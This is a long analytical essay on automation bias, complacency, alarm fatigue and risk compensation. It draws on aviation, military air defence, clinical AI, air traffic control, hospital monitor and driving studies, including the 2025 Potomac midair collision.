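When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) put 25 professional pilots in a simulator, the pilots made the same errors as students playing a flight game for course credit, who might simply not have cared. The pilots missed about 55% of the automation failures that came without an alert, and those with more flying experience tended to catch fewer. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although other indicators showed no fire. Yet in a questionnaire after the session, pilots said that such a message alone would not be enough to confirm a fire.

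Parasuraman and Manzey explain both complacency and automation bias as effects of attention in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). An operator with several tasks has to divide attention among them. A manual task such as steering an aircraft needs constant attention, because the aircraft soon goes off course without it. An automated task needs none while the automation works, so the operator's attention drifts towards the manual work. Since nothing bad happens, the operator learns that the drift was harmless. Noticing a failure can break the cycle, but an operator who has stopped checking is less likely to notice one.

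Expertise does little to prevent this over-reliance. Experts learn what they can safely ignore, and an experienced pilot has thousands of hours of evidence that the automation is one of those things. The review found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it.

Checking an aid's diagnosis doesn't always help either. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found three ways in which people came to follow a wrong diagnosis. Some didn't gather enough information to test it. Some saw contradictory information and discounted it. Others called up the right readings but didn't take them in, so a supervisor would have thought they had verified the diagnosis properly. Encouragingly, a failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of successes did.

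Automation can also narrow the search when experts do look for alternatives. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1994 study in which a computer gave pilots a poor route plan. Many of these pilots explored fewer alternatives than pilots given no plan.

### When the backup becomes the cue

Operators can misuse protective automation, unlike an autopilot, by treating it as their primary device instead of as a backup. This is usually called primary-backup inversion. Wiener and Curry asked when operators do this with warning systems and whether it was sound practice. An airliner's altitude alert, for example, sounds as the aircraft nears the altitude the crew has selected. The pilot is supposed to watch the altimeter and level off, with the alert as a backup in case of a lapse. After the tone has come on time for a few thousand flights, the pilot may start to treat it as the signal to begin paying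 attention.

Over-reliance does harm by removing a layer of protection that everyone thinks is still there. Suppose that a pilot without an alert would overshoot 1 assigned altitude in 100, and that the alert fails 1 time in 1,000. If the pilot keeps watching and the two kinds of failure are independent, the aircraft overshoots 1 time in 100,000. If the pilot relies on the alert alone, it overshoots 1 time in 1,000, which is a hundred times as often as the designers intended but still a tenth as often as with no alert. Relying on the alert alone is worse than having none only if the alert fails more often than the pilot would. If it failed 1 time in 20, a pilot who relied on it would overshoot five times as often as a pilot without one.

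Accidents rarely show whether a crew was relying on a warning. Wiener (1993), in *Intervention Strategies for the Management of Human Error*, lists the 1987 crash of Northwest flight 255 at Detroit among the disasters that show how vulnerable systems are to human error. The crew tried to take off without extending the flaps, which the wing needs for lift at low speed. A warning should have sounded, but it had no electrical power. The NTSB blamed the crew's failure to run the taxi checklist and listed the unpowered warning as a contributing factor. Nobody can tell whether years of flying with a working warning had made the crew less careful with the checklist.

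Pilots of light aircraft are still being warned about over-reliance. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports a briefing, published on 16 November 2026, in which the US General Aviation Joint Safety Committee warned pilots against relying too heavily on autopilots. An autopilot can hold heading and altitude while ice builds up or fuel drains unevenly, and so hide the problem until it is serious. Some light-aircraft autopilots also can't compare the aircraft's position with the terrain, so they will fly a steady course into a hill. A pilot who expects such an autopilot to keep the aircraft safe is treating ordinary automation as if it were protective.

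The committee's figures don't show how much of the problem is due to over-reliance. The committee estimates that there are about 40 CFIT accidents a year in general aviation, roughly half of them fatal. In 11 of the 41 such accidents it studied, pilots flew by sight into cloud or poor visibility, and all 11 were fatal. Walsh's report gives no count of accidents in which a pilot relied too much on an autopilot.

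Wiener describes a simulator study that provides some evidence against the broader fear that automation replaces many small errors with a few large ones, a fear he had helped to spread. Crews flew the same demanding session in either a traditional DC-9 or its highly automated relative, the MD-88, and the severity of their errors did not differ significantly between the two aircraft. Wiener deserves credit for reporting a result that went against his own hypothesis, but a single simulator session, with crews who know that someone is watching, is not a good test of habits that form over years.

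### Trained to trust: the Patriot shootdowns

Operators can learn over-reliance from their organisation as well as from their own experience with a machine. The US Army taught it with the Patriot, a ground-based system that detects and shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

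A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every hostile missile. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Board wrote that operators were "trained to trust the system's software". It considered that approach suitable for a heavy missile attack, but no such attack occurred. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

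When hazards are that rare, even an excellent classifier will give mostly false alarms, as in the earlier worked example. Operators with long experience of false alarms might have learned to doubt the system's warnings, but the Patriot crews had had little chance to, and their training didn't make up for it. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had trained on generic threats, not on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

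John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since its early years, led the Army's study of the human side. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes a culture in Patriot units of "react quickly, engage early, and trust the system without question". He blames two decisions the Army made well before the war. It automated the operators' work without considering what supervising the machine would require of them, and then trained them in set drills, as though supervising were easier than doing the job by hand. Hawley argues that it is harder, because a supervisor needs enough expertise to know when the machine is wrong. Testing had also shown that the system sometimes misidentified what it tracked, but this did little to change how units trained.

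In the laboratory, Skitka's students gradually came to rely on an aid whose faults they knew about, whereas the Patriot crews were taught as doctrine to trust their system before they had much experience of it in war. Parasuraman and Riley would class much of the crews' over-trust as abuse of automation by the Army's managers.

Too much trust in the machine does not fully explain why the crew fired on the Tornado. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on radars like theirs. They had about a minute to decide, poor communications with other units, and no identification signal from the Tornado, so a sceptical crew might have fired too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides the sources of automation bias into users, technical design and organisations, and Patriot had problems at all three levels. The report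 contrasts Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air-defence system, whose crews keep closer control. But closer control did not prevent a similar error in 1988, when the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. They believed it was descending towards them, although their own system's data showed it climbing.

### Clinicians working with AI warnings

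Researchers can measure over-reliance better in medicine than in war, because they can show the same scan to clinicians with and without a machine's help. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. In a British study, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) chose a set of cases that included many cancers the software had failed to mark. Readers who used the software recognised about a fifth of those cancers, while a separate group without it recognised nearly half.

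The software may harm the most skilled readers' performance most. In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed data from 50 readers and found that the software raised detection of the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers, but lowered detection of the difficult ones by 14.5 points among the six best. Six readers is a small sample, but the result is plausible, since a reader who is better than the software has more to lose by waiting for it.

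Wrong prompts cause errors, as missing ones do. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the inexperienced and about 46% among the very experienced.

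In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had introduced an AI that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Doctors who have grown used to the highlighting may search less actively without it. But the study was observational, and the clinics were also doing many more colonoscopies by the second period, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain some of the decline.

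The other study was a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues of 44 physicians who had all taken a course on using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. Those who received erroneous advice in three of the cases scored 73% on average, and those whose advice contained no deliberate errors scored 85%. The result suggests that general training in AI does not solve the problem, although the trial tested diagnostic advice rather than warnings.

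These studies mostly measure what happens when the machine is wrong or absent. Finding out whether patients are better off requires counting all the cases, as in Skitka's table. The Swedish MASAI trial did so with more than 100,000 women. In the AI group, AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms and sorted them by risk, so that one radiologist instead of two read most of them. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women emerging between screenings in the AI group, compared with 1.76 under standard reading. The difference could be due to chance, but the AI group was clearly no worse off, with far less human reading. The benefits of automation can therefore outweigh the harm from over-reliance.

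### Whether complacency explains anything

Some researchers think "complacency" is only another name for a missed failure. Moray and Inagaki, in *Attention and complacency* (2000), argued that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often the operator should have checked the automation. A person who checks at the best possible rate will still miss some failures, so a missed failure does not by itself show complacency.

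A simple model supports them. Suppose that automation fails λ times an hour, that each check costs c in lost attention, and that a failure does harm k for every hour it goes unnoticed. An operator who checks every τ hours notices a failure after τ/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is then

c/τ + λkτ/2

which is lowest when τ = √(2c/λk). If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. Say that it was best to check every six minutes when the system failed once in 10 hours. When it fails once in 1,000 hours, the best interval is an hour. An experimenter who gives credit only for failures noticed within three minutes would find that the first operator caught half of them and the second only 5%. The second looks dreadfully complacent, but both are checking exactly as often as they should. Over 1,000 hours, the first operator misses about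 50 failures and the second about one.

The defence is weaker where protective automation matters most. The model assumes that harm builds up steadily, but an unnoticed fault in a terrain system may do no harm for a while and then kill everyone on board. Suppose instead that a failure causes a loss L unless someone notices it within w hours. A check has a chance of about λw of finding such a failure in time, so it is worth making when λwL > c. With one failure in 1,000 hours and three minutes to notice it, only 1 check in 20,000 finds anything. Checking every three minutes is still worthwhile if the loss is more than 20,000 times the cost of a check. An airline crew may have that much at stake, unlike a student playing for points.

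In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel argued more broadly that terms such as complacency replace one label with another without describing any mechanism. Explanations based on such terms are also nearly impossible to disprove, because an analyst can apply them after any accident in which somebody failed to notice something. Alberdi et al. (2009) raised a similar but more practical concern about the term "over-reliance". It suggests that the user has a bad attitude, so managers respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

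Suppose mammogram software marks 90% of cancers and half of healthy scans. When it marks nothing, the odds of cancer fall to a fifth of what they were. Someone reading the scan who then becomes less suspicious is using the evidence correctly, but will miss more of the cancers the software missed than they would without the software. This is over-reliance only if their suspicion falls further than the odds do.

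Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and his colleagues in 2008 that large bodies of experiments support the concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on). They argued that researchers can measure these concepts separately from the performance they are supposed to explain, and that the concepts yield predictions that could turn out false. This is a good defence of trust and workload, but a weaker one of complacency, because many of the experiments up to then had inferred complacency from missed failures, as Moray and Inagaki had complained.

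Better evidence came from recording what people looked at. In an experiment also published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used a simulated process plant in which they knew exactly which readings a person needed to verify each of an aid's diagnoses. They logged the readings that participants called up. People typically checked less than they needed to, and those who had seen the aid fail during training checked more. Measuring complacency as a shortfall in checking separates it from its outcome, because people can check too little even when nothing goes wrong.

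The older experiments also fit optimal checking less well than the critics suggest. In the 1993 study, the constant and varying routines missed the same share of malfunctions on average, but people caught far more of them with the varying one. The critics could fairly answer that a changeable machine is worth watching more closely, but this would have to explain a very large difference. If Skitka's aided students had sensibly traded gauge-watching for better steering, they should have steered better than the students without an aid, but the two groups' steering did not differ significantly.

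The critics are right about accident reports, where investigators seldom know what the crew looked at. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami were trying to fix a landing-gear light and didn't notice that the autopilot had stopped holding their altitude. Wiener and Curry note that an altitude alert is audible on the cockpit recording, but the crew did not react, and the aircraft flew into the ground. Calling the crew complacent adds nothing to the account that the captain and first officer had taken the light apart and were struggling to put it back together.

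## Whether frequent false alarms are enough to make people stop responding

If false alarms alone make people stop responding, people should respond less wherever false alarms are common. In the laboratory, people responded less mainly when they were busy or could not check the alarm. These results may not apply to controllers and nurses, who work with alarms for years and whose missed alarms can kill someone.

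### Air traffic controllers and conflict alerts

Radar software gives air traffic controllers a conflict alert when two aircraft are dangerously close or seem likely to be soon. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for a cry-wolf effect in radar records of 497 of these alerts at five facilities (*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, 2009). For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the change took, and whether the two aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

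Wickens and colleagues found that 47% of the alerts air traffic controllers received were false. Facilities with the most false alerts did not have slower responses to true alerts, more true alerts with no response, or more aircraft coming too close. All three would be expected if false alerts made controllers less willing to respond. Controllers had often acted before the alert, apparently because they had seen the conflict coming.

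This result counts against the simple false-alarm view, but more than half of the alerts in the study were true. Under the cost rule, a controller should therefore respond to every alert, even if a needless response were as bad as a miss. Controllers can evidently cope with about one false alert for each true one, but we can't tell from this study how they would treat alerts that were 99% false.

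Radar records also don't show whether a controller heeded the alerts or ignored them and watched the screen carefully, since either controller would move the aircraft in time. The study is therefore good evidence that false alerts did no measurable harm at these facilities, but weaker evidence that controllers were still heeding the alerts. It had only about 260 true alerts to compare across five facilities, so it could also have missed a modest effect.

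Estimates of how many conflict alerts are useless vary widely, probably because an alert can be true and still come too late to help. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, put the share of nuisance alerts at 62% in en route control (between airports) and 44% in terminal control (near airports). The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives a range of 81% to 87%. It draws on a 2007 FAA study by Allendoerfer and colleagues, *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, in which controllers who acted on a conflict did so before the alert 67% of the time.

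Counting those late alerts as nuisances too would explain the difference. Near airports, 44% plus 67% of the remaining 56% is about 82%, and en route, 62% plus 67% of the remaining 38% is about 87%.

The share of alerts that are false also differs from the number of alerts a controller hears. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* counted 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months, 313 of them false. A controller there would have little reason to believe the next alert, but the alerts would hardly interrupt anyone's work because they averaged fewer than one a day. In a busy tower, alerts could be a constant distraction even if they were often true.

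### Nurses and bedside monitors

Hospitals provide a harder test, because a much larger share of their alarms are useless. Hospital staff call the cry-wolf effect alarm fatigue. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, named it the most common contributing factor in serious alarm-related incidents. But there was little direct evidence of alarm fatigue at the time, according to *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015).

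Researchers filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in each room. They called an alarm actionable if it correctly described the patient's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward were not actionable.

In intensive care, most of the useless alarms were nuisance alerts, which described the patient correctly but called for no action. About 76% of all alarms there were correct, but only 13% called for action. On the ward, 39% were correct and 1% called for action. None of the ward's 266 heart-rate alarms needed a response, although 87% were correct. A different threshold might prevent those alarms.

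The researchers then timed how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in, after a potentially critical alarm that sounded when no staff were there. They compared these times with the number of useless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours:

| Useless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
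|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after 80 or more useless alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. This is roughly what the false-alarm view predicts. However, the bottom row represents only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the study was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the patients were. A patient who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may well need more of the nurse's time for other reasons.

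A larger study at the same hospital, again led by Bonafide, took several such influences into account, and the effect disappeared. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* says that the team analysed 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 patients. Of the 11,745 alarms, only 50 were actionable, or about 1 in 235, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). The number of useless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to how fast nurses responded. Several other things did:

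| Influence | Faster response | Slower response |
|---|---|---|
| Type of alarm | Lethal heart rhythm: 1.2 minutes | Anything else: 10.4 minutes |
| Nurse's patients | One: 3.5 minutes | More than two: 10.6 minutes |
| Nurse's experience | Under a year: 4.4 minutes | A year or more: 8.8 minutes |
| Patient's service | Complex care: 5.3 minutes | Other: 11.1 minutes |
| Patient's earlier alarms | Some needed intervention: 5.5 minutes | None did: 10.7 minutes |
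| Family in the room | No: 6.3 minutes | Yes: 11.7 minutes |

Most of these differences fit the cost rule. Nurses came sooner when an alarm was more likely to be real or more dangerous to ignore, and when they had fewer other patients to leave. They came later when family members were in the room, perhaps because a parent could call for help. Bonafide's team suggested that nurses intuitively judge how likely an alarm is to signal a life-threatening problem. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) similarly found that nurses used clinical and contextual details to decide how to respond. The nurses thought intervention was necessary in only 14 of the 207 responses observed.

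Nurses' slow average response to alarms is less dangerous than it looks if they can pick out the alarms that matter. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia reports that nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average, and concludes that they are very good at predicting which alarms will be important. However, this finding is based on at most 50 alarms.

The way researchers identify actionable alarms may also make nurses seem quicker to respond to them than they are. Suppose a child's oxygen level dips and recovers on its own after three minutes. A nurse who arrives within one minute may treat the child, which makes the alarm actionable. A nurse who arrives after five minutes finds nothing to treat, so the same alarm may be classed as non-actionable. The 2015 definition guarded against this by including alarms that should have led to treatment, but reviewers may struggle to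 recognise those from a video.

The later study doesn't rule out false alarms as a cause, though. It compared nurses who had heard many useless alarms in the past two hours with nurses who had heard fewer, but they all worked on a unit where more than 99% of alarms were useless. They may have learned long before to expect alarms to be useless, in which case hearing more of them over two hours would have little effect on how they responded.

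Responses were slow overall, which fits this idea. Healio reports an adjusted median of 10.4 minutes, and the hospital reports an average of seven. Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast as the others, which also fits. But new nurses may hurry because they can't yet tell which alarms matter, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

Surveys of nurses suggest that useless alarms are only part of the problem. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (AF stands for alarm fatigue), three factors together explained about a fifth of the variation in nurses' reported fatigue: frequent alarms that needed no action, trust lost through false alarms, and silencing or deactivating alarms. The last may be a result of fatigue rather than a cause. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* found only weak correlations between alarm fatigue and the reasons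 nurses gave for missing care.

Guidance for nurses may help a little even without better monitors. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that the share of effective responses in intensive care units rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after the researchers introduced a manual on handling alarms. The study only compared responses before and after the change, so something else may have contributed to the rise. It also counted silencing an alarm without investigating it as ineffective, although a nurse who does that sometimes already knows what set it off.

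### The conflict alert over Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. A conflict alert had begun in the control tower 26 seconds earlier. The NTSB's evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the controller had heard too many useless alerts to take this one seriously.

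The controller had asked the jet's crew to land on runway 33 instead of the main runway, which meant a circling approach across the river. The helicopter was flying south on a published route along the river's eastern shore. Even at the route's maximum height of 200 feet, a helicopter over the shoreline would pass only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to that runway. This helicopter was above the 200-foot limit, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

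| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 2 minutes | The controller points out the jet to the helicopter crew. The instructor pilot reports it in sight and asks to keep clear of it by eye, and the controller agrees. |
| 26 seconds | The conflict alert begins in the tower. |
| About 20 seconds | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they can see the jet. In the jet's cockpit, TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic". |
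| 17 seconds | The controller instructs the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but one of its pilots briefly presses a transmit switch and blocks part of the message. The instructor pilot again reports an aircraft in sight. |
| About 1 second | The jet's crew see the helicopter. |

Conflict alerts were common in this tower. Staff told investigators that they heard them "often", sometimes for aircraft whose paths were diverging. Alert tones are audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the last 30 minutes, and radar replays of the last 18 minutes show five separate alerts. The software detects conflicts in three ways, some based on where aircraft are heading and others on where they are now. But the tone and the flashing letters on the screen are always the same, so the controller has to work out how serious each conflict is.

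The NTSB concluded that alerts that indicated severity would reduce controllers' mental load and probably speed up their response to the worst conflicts. It was more tentative about desensitization, warning that frequent nuisance alerts "may desensitize controllers". *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026), a presentation to the board by one of its human-performance investigators, called desensitization "a concern". But the NTSB did not find that desensitization had affected this controller, and did not list it in the probable cause or contributing factors.

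The controller's quick response is evidence against desensitization. He spoke to the helicopter crew about six seconds after the alert began, and he spent part of that time finishing an exchange with another helicopter. He recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so he may not have needed the alert. The best hint of desensitization is that the tower's supervisor didn't remember the alert, but the NTSB attributed the supervisor's reduced alertness to complacency and to having supervised for more than two hours.

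The more serious problem was that the controller asked the helicopter crew a question instead of warning them, and never warned the jet's crew. Under FAA rules, he should have immediately warned both crews and, if feasible, told them how to avoid each other.

The NTSB blamed workload for much of this. The controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, although enough staff were on duty to split the work between two people. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was responsible for 12 aircraft. In the last two minutes, he and the pilots made 29 transmissions, about one every four seconds. Asking whether the crew could see the jet took less thought than composing a warning with a position, a distance and an instruction.

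### How visual separation changed the meaning of an alert

The controller's question also made sense because the helicopter crew had already agreed to keep clear of the jet. Under visual separation, a pilot who can see another aircraft becomes responsible for staying away from it, and no minimum distance applies. Without that agreement, the controller would have had to keep the two aircraft at least 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet apart vertically.

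If controllers had always applied those minimums, they would probably have had to hold helicopters back and send landing jets around again. To keep traffic moving, they approved visual separation as early as they could. One testified that it was "paramount" to efficient operations.

This practice made an alert much less informative. As the alert that night shows, the software sounded whether or not a pilot had agreed to keep clear. An alert could therefore mean only that two aircraft were close together, which the controller often knew because he had approved it. Such encounters were common and almost always harmless. Between January 2018 and February 2025, an aeroplane and a helicopter on one of the two river routes were recorded within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times.

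Pilots had also adapted to the practice. One Army instructor said he sometimes answered a traffic call before seeing the other aircraft if he knew it was far away. The NTSB thought the instructor pilot on the accident flight had probably acquired the same habit, and it compared this drift to the normalization of deviance. That term also fits Alaskan pilots' use of the inhibit switch.

The controller responded to the alert with the quickest check he had, which was to ask the pilot. He got a wrong answer because the pilot had not positively identified the jet, and the check took several of the last 20 seconds. The NTSB's probable cause included overreliance on visual separation and the placement of a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path.

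### Why the jet's crew received no instruction

TCAS in the jet had detected the helicopter, but during a descent it suppresses all instructions to pilots, called resolution advisories, below 900 feet above the ground. The crew therefore received only a traffic advisory. PSA trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and these two were busy with a circling approach at night. It also trained them to obey a resolution advisory promptly, even against a controller's instructions. The NTSB thought they would probably have obeyed one, and that doing so might have prevented the collision.

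The height limit exists to prevent nuisance alerts. When engineers set it, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger resolution advisories in aircraft about to land. An instruction to descend would also be dangerous so near the ground, and a needless climb would mean abandoning a landing. Newer transponders can signal that an aircraft is on the ground, which makes alerts from waiting aircraft easier to avoid, but nobody lowered the limit.

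Nuisance alerts can therefore lead to deaths even when nobody ignores an alarm, because designers may remove useful alerts along with the useless ones. The NTSB simulated the accident with ACAS Xa, the planned successor to TCAS. With the existing height limit, the crew would have received their traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still no resolution advisory. Allowing resolution advisories down to 300 feet reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90%.

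FAA studies suggest that ACAS Xa would produce 65% fewer alerts overall, though no aircraft carried it in service when the NTSB reported in January 2026. The board asked the FAA to evaluate lower limits and to require them only if they proved safe. That caution seems right, because a simulation of one accident doesn't show how many safe landings a lower limit might interrupt.

The Army's practice of limiting position broadcasts made less difference than one might expect. Since 2020, most aircraft near large US airports have had to broadcast their satellite-derived position at least once a second through ADS-B Out. Military aircraft on sensitive missions are exempt. The helicopter's unit used older transponder modes on sensitive flights and prohibited crews from changing modes in the air. It treated training along mission routes as sensitive, including this flight, which was a check of a pilot's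 proficiency.

The crew probably tried to broadcast anyway. Before heading down the river, they switched to a transponder mode that should have sent out their position, but the transponder had been installed with incorrect settings and did not send it. FAA records showed no such broadcasts from this helicopter in the previous two years.

The NTSB concluded that the missing broadcasts did not contribute to the accident. Radar was already tracking the helicopter, so the tower's conflict alert would have come at about the same time with the broadcasts on, and the jet had no equipment to receive them. The board still wanted the military to let crews turn them on in flight, because newer collision-avoidance systems work best when every aircraft broadcasts.

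The helicopter crew did have tablets that could receive such broadcasts from other aircraft. In a simulation, the tablets' software produced an alert about the jet 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots rarely looked at their tablets when flying low along the river, and the alert's sound didn't reach their helmets, so the crew would not have heard it over the helicopter's noise.

### What else decides whether people respond

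Frequent false alarms alone don't seem to be enough to make people stop responding. People also use whatever else they know about the situation, and their response depends heavily on their workload. On a unit where nearly every alarm was useless, nurses with one patient responded about three times as fast as nurses with more than two. In Washington, workload affected the quality of the response more than its speed.

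It also matters how easily the operator can check the hazard and respond. A controller can usually look at the radar screen, and responding may take only a few words on the radio. In the 2015 hospital study, the message on a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so she had to leave her other patients and walk to the room to find out more. Ignoring a conflict alert also risks a collision, while most bedside alarms warn of something much milder.

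We therefore can't tell from the controllers' better record how much false alarms matter. A far smaller share of their alerts were false than of the nurses' alerts. They also had an easier way to check alerts, needed less effort to respond and had more to lose from a miss. Any of these differences could explain why the cry-wolf effect seemed to be absent.

A randomised trial on hospital wards could separate these influences by changing four things independently:

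- **False alarms:** the monitors either sound every alarm or hold back those that correct themselves within a few seconds.
- **Checking:** the nurse's phone shows either just the room number or the patient's readings as well.
- **Workload:** the ward has either its usual staff or an extra nurse.
- **Cost of responding:** each nurse's patients are either in neighbouring rooms or far apart.

Wards would work under the 16 combinations in random order, and reviewers who didn't know how quickly the nurse had come would decide which alarms had needed action. If false alarms alone are enough to make nurses stop responding, holding them back should speed up the response to real alarms even when nurses can check easily and have time to spare. If false alarms matter only in combination with something else, holding them back should help mainly when nurses are busy or can't see the readings.

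The trial would have to be large. The 2017 study recorded one actionable alarm for every 11 hours of video, so collecting 800 of them, enough for 400 on each side of every comparison, would take about 8,800 hours. In practice it would take longer, because researchers can't tell whether a nurse would have come to an alarm that sounded while she was already in the room. Each combination would also have to be tested for months, since nurses who have spent years learning that alarms are useless may be slow to learn otherwise.

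## Whether protection makes people watch less or take more risk: evidence from driving

A driver whose car brakes automatically in an emergency is safer if she drives as before, but she loses some of the added safety if she goes faster, follows more closely or looks at her phone. Researchers have argued since the 1970s about how much safety people lose this way. Driving is useful for studying the question because car crashes are common enough to count in the hundreds of thousands, while aircraft seldom fly into terrain.

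### Taking more risk and watching less

Risk compensation means responding to protection by behaving more dangerously. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 with a study of US safety standards that had put seat belts and other features in cars. He argued that drivers would trade some of their new safety for more "driving intensity", and concluded that the standards had not reduced deaths overall. Later work proved his results wrong, according to *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper about the same argument in HIV prevention.

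The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982 with risk homeostasis, the theory that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour to return to it, much as a thermostat returns a room to its set temperature. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes risk compensation, which researchers can observe in behaviour, from risk homeostasis, a proposed psychological mechanism behind it.

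Compensation doesn't need a thermostat. Suppose a driver picks the speed v that makes a journey cheapest, where lost time costs a/v and the expected cost of a crash is skv⁴. (Fatal crashes rise roughly with the fourth power of speed.) Here a and k are constants, and s is 1 for an ordinary car. The total cost is

a/v + skv⁴

which is lowest when v = (a/4sk)^(1/5). A device that halves the danger at any given speed reduces s to 0.5, and the driver's best speed then rises by 15%. Crash costs fall by 13%, not by the 50% that an engineer would predict, so the driver has spent about three quarters of the added safety on speed. Risk homeostasis predicts that she will spend all of it. But a driver who doesn't know about the device, or who is stuck in traffic, keeps the full 50%.

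Reduced monitoring differs from risk compensation in that people pay less attention to a task rather than attempt a harder one. A driver who takes a bend faster because she trusts her brakes makes her task harder. If she keeps to her old speed but reads a text message, the task is the same but she knows less about what is happening on the road. A speeding fine might deter her from taking the bend faster but would not stop her from reading the message.

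Studies of seat belts have produced results that seem to conflict, which helps explain why the argument has lasted. In a Dutch road test described in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless?*, people who habitually refused to wear belts drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later when they wore them at the experimenter's request. But when Newfoundland made belts compulsory, researchers who compared its drivers with those of Nova Scotia found no sign of higher speeds or shorter gaps between cars. The two results are compatible, because the Dutch volunteers were an unusual group who would almost certainly have noticed the belt, and a change among drivers like them could easily be too small to detect in an average over a whole province.

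### The Munich taxis

*Improved safety through improved technical measures* reports the best-known test of risk homeostasis. Anti-lock brakes (ABS) keep the wheels from locking under hard braking, so the driver can still steer and usually stops sooner on a wet road. The researchers chose ABS because it had done well in tests but few cars had it yet. They predicted that it would not reduce accidents in the long run because it did not change how much risk drivers were willing to accept.

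Researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without ABS. From 1981 to 1983, the cabs with ABS crashed slightly more often than the others. In 1985 and 1986, the researchers studied the drivers' acceleration, behaviour and attitudes.

Wilde gives more details in his book *Target Risk*. The company's cabs had 747 accidents in the period, and the difference between cabs with and without ABS was small enough to be due to chance. Observers posing as passengers, who did not know which cabs had ABS, found that drivers with ABS took bends more sharply, kept less accurately to their lanes and caused more conflicts with other traffic.

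This is a strong design for a road study, because random assignment rules out the possibility that careful people chose the better brakes. Drivers' behaviour does seem to have changed. But the researchers identified six kinds of compensation, and one of them was inattentive driving by people who felt safer. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the change came from risk-taking and how much from reduced monitoring.

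The result is also weaker evidence for full compensation than it seems. Although the difference could be due to chance, ABS may still have helped a little, and nobody knows how much it would have helped if the drivers had not changed how they drove. Most city braking is gentle and on dry roads, where ABS makes little difference.

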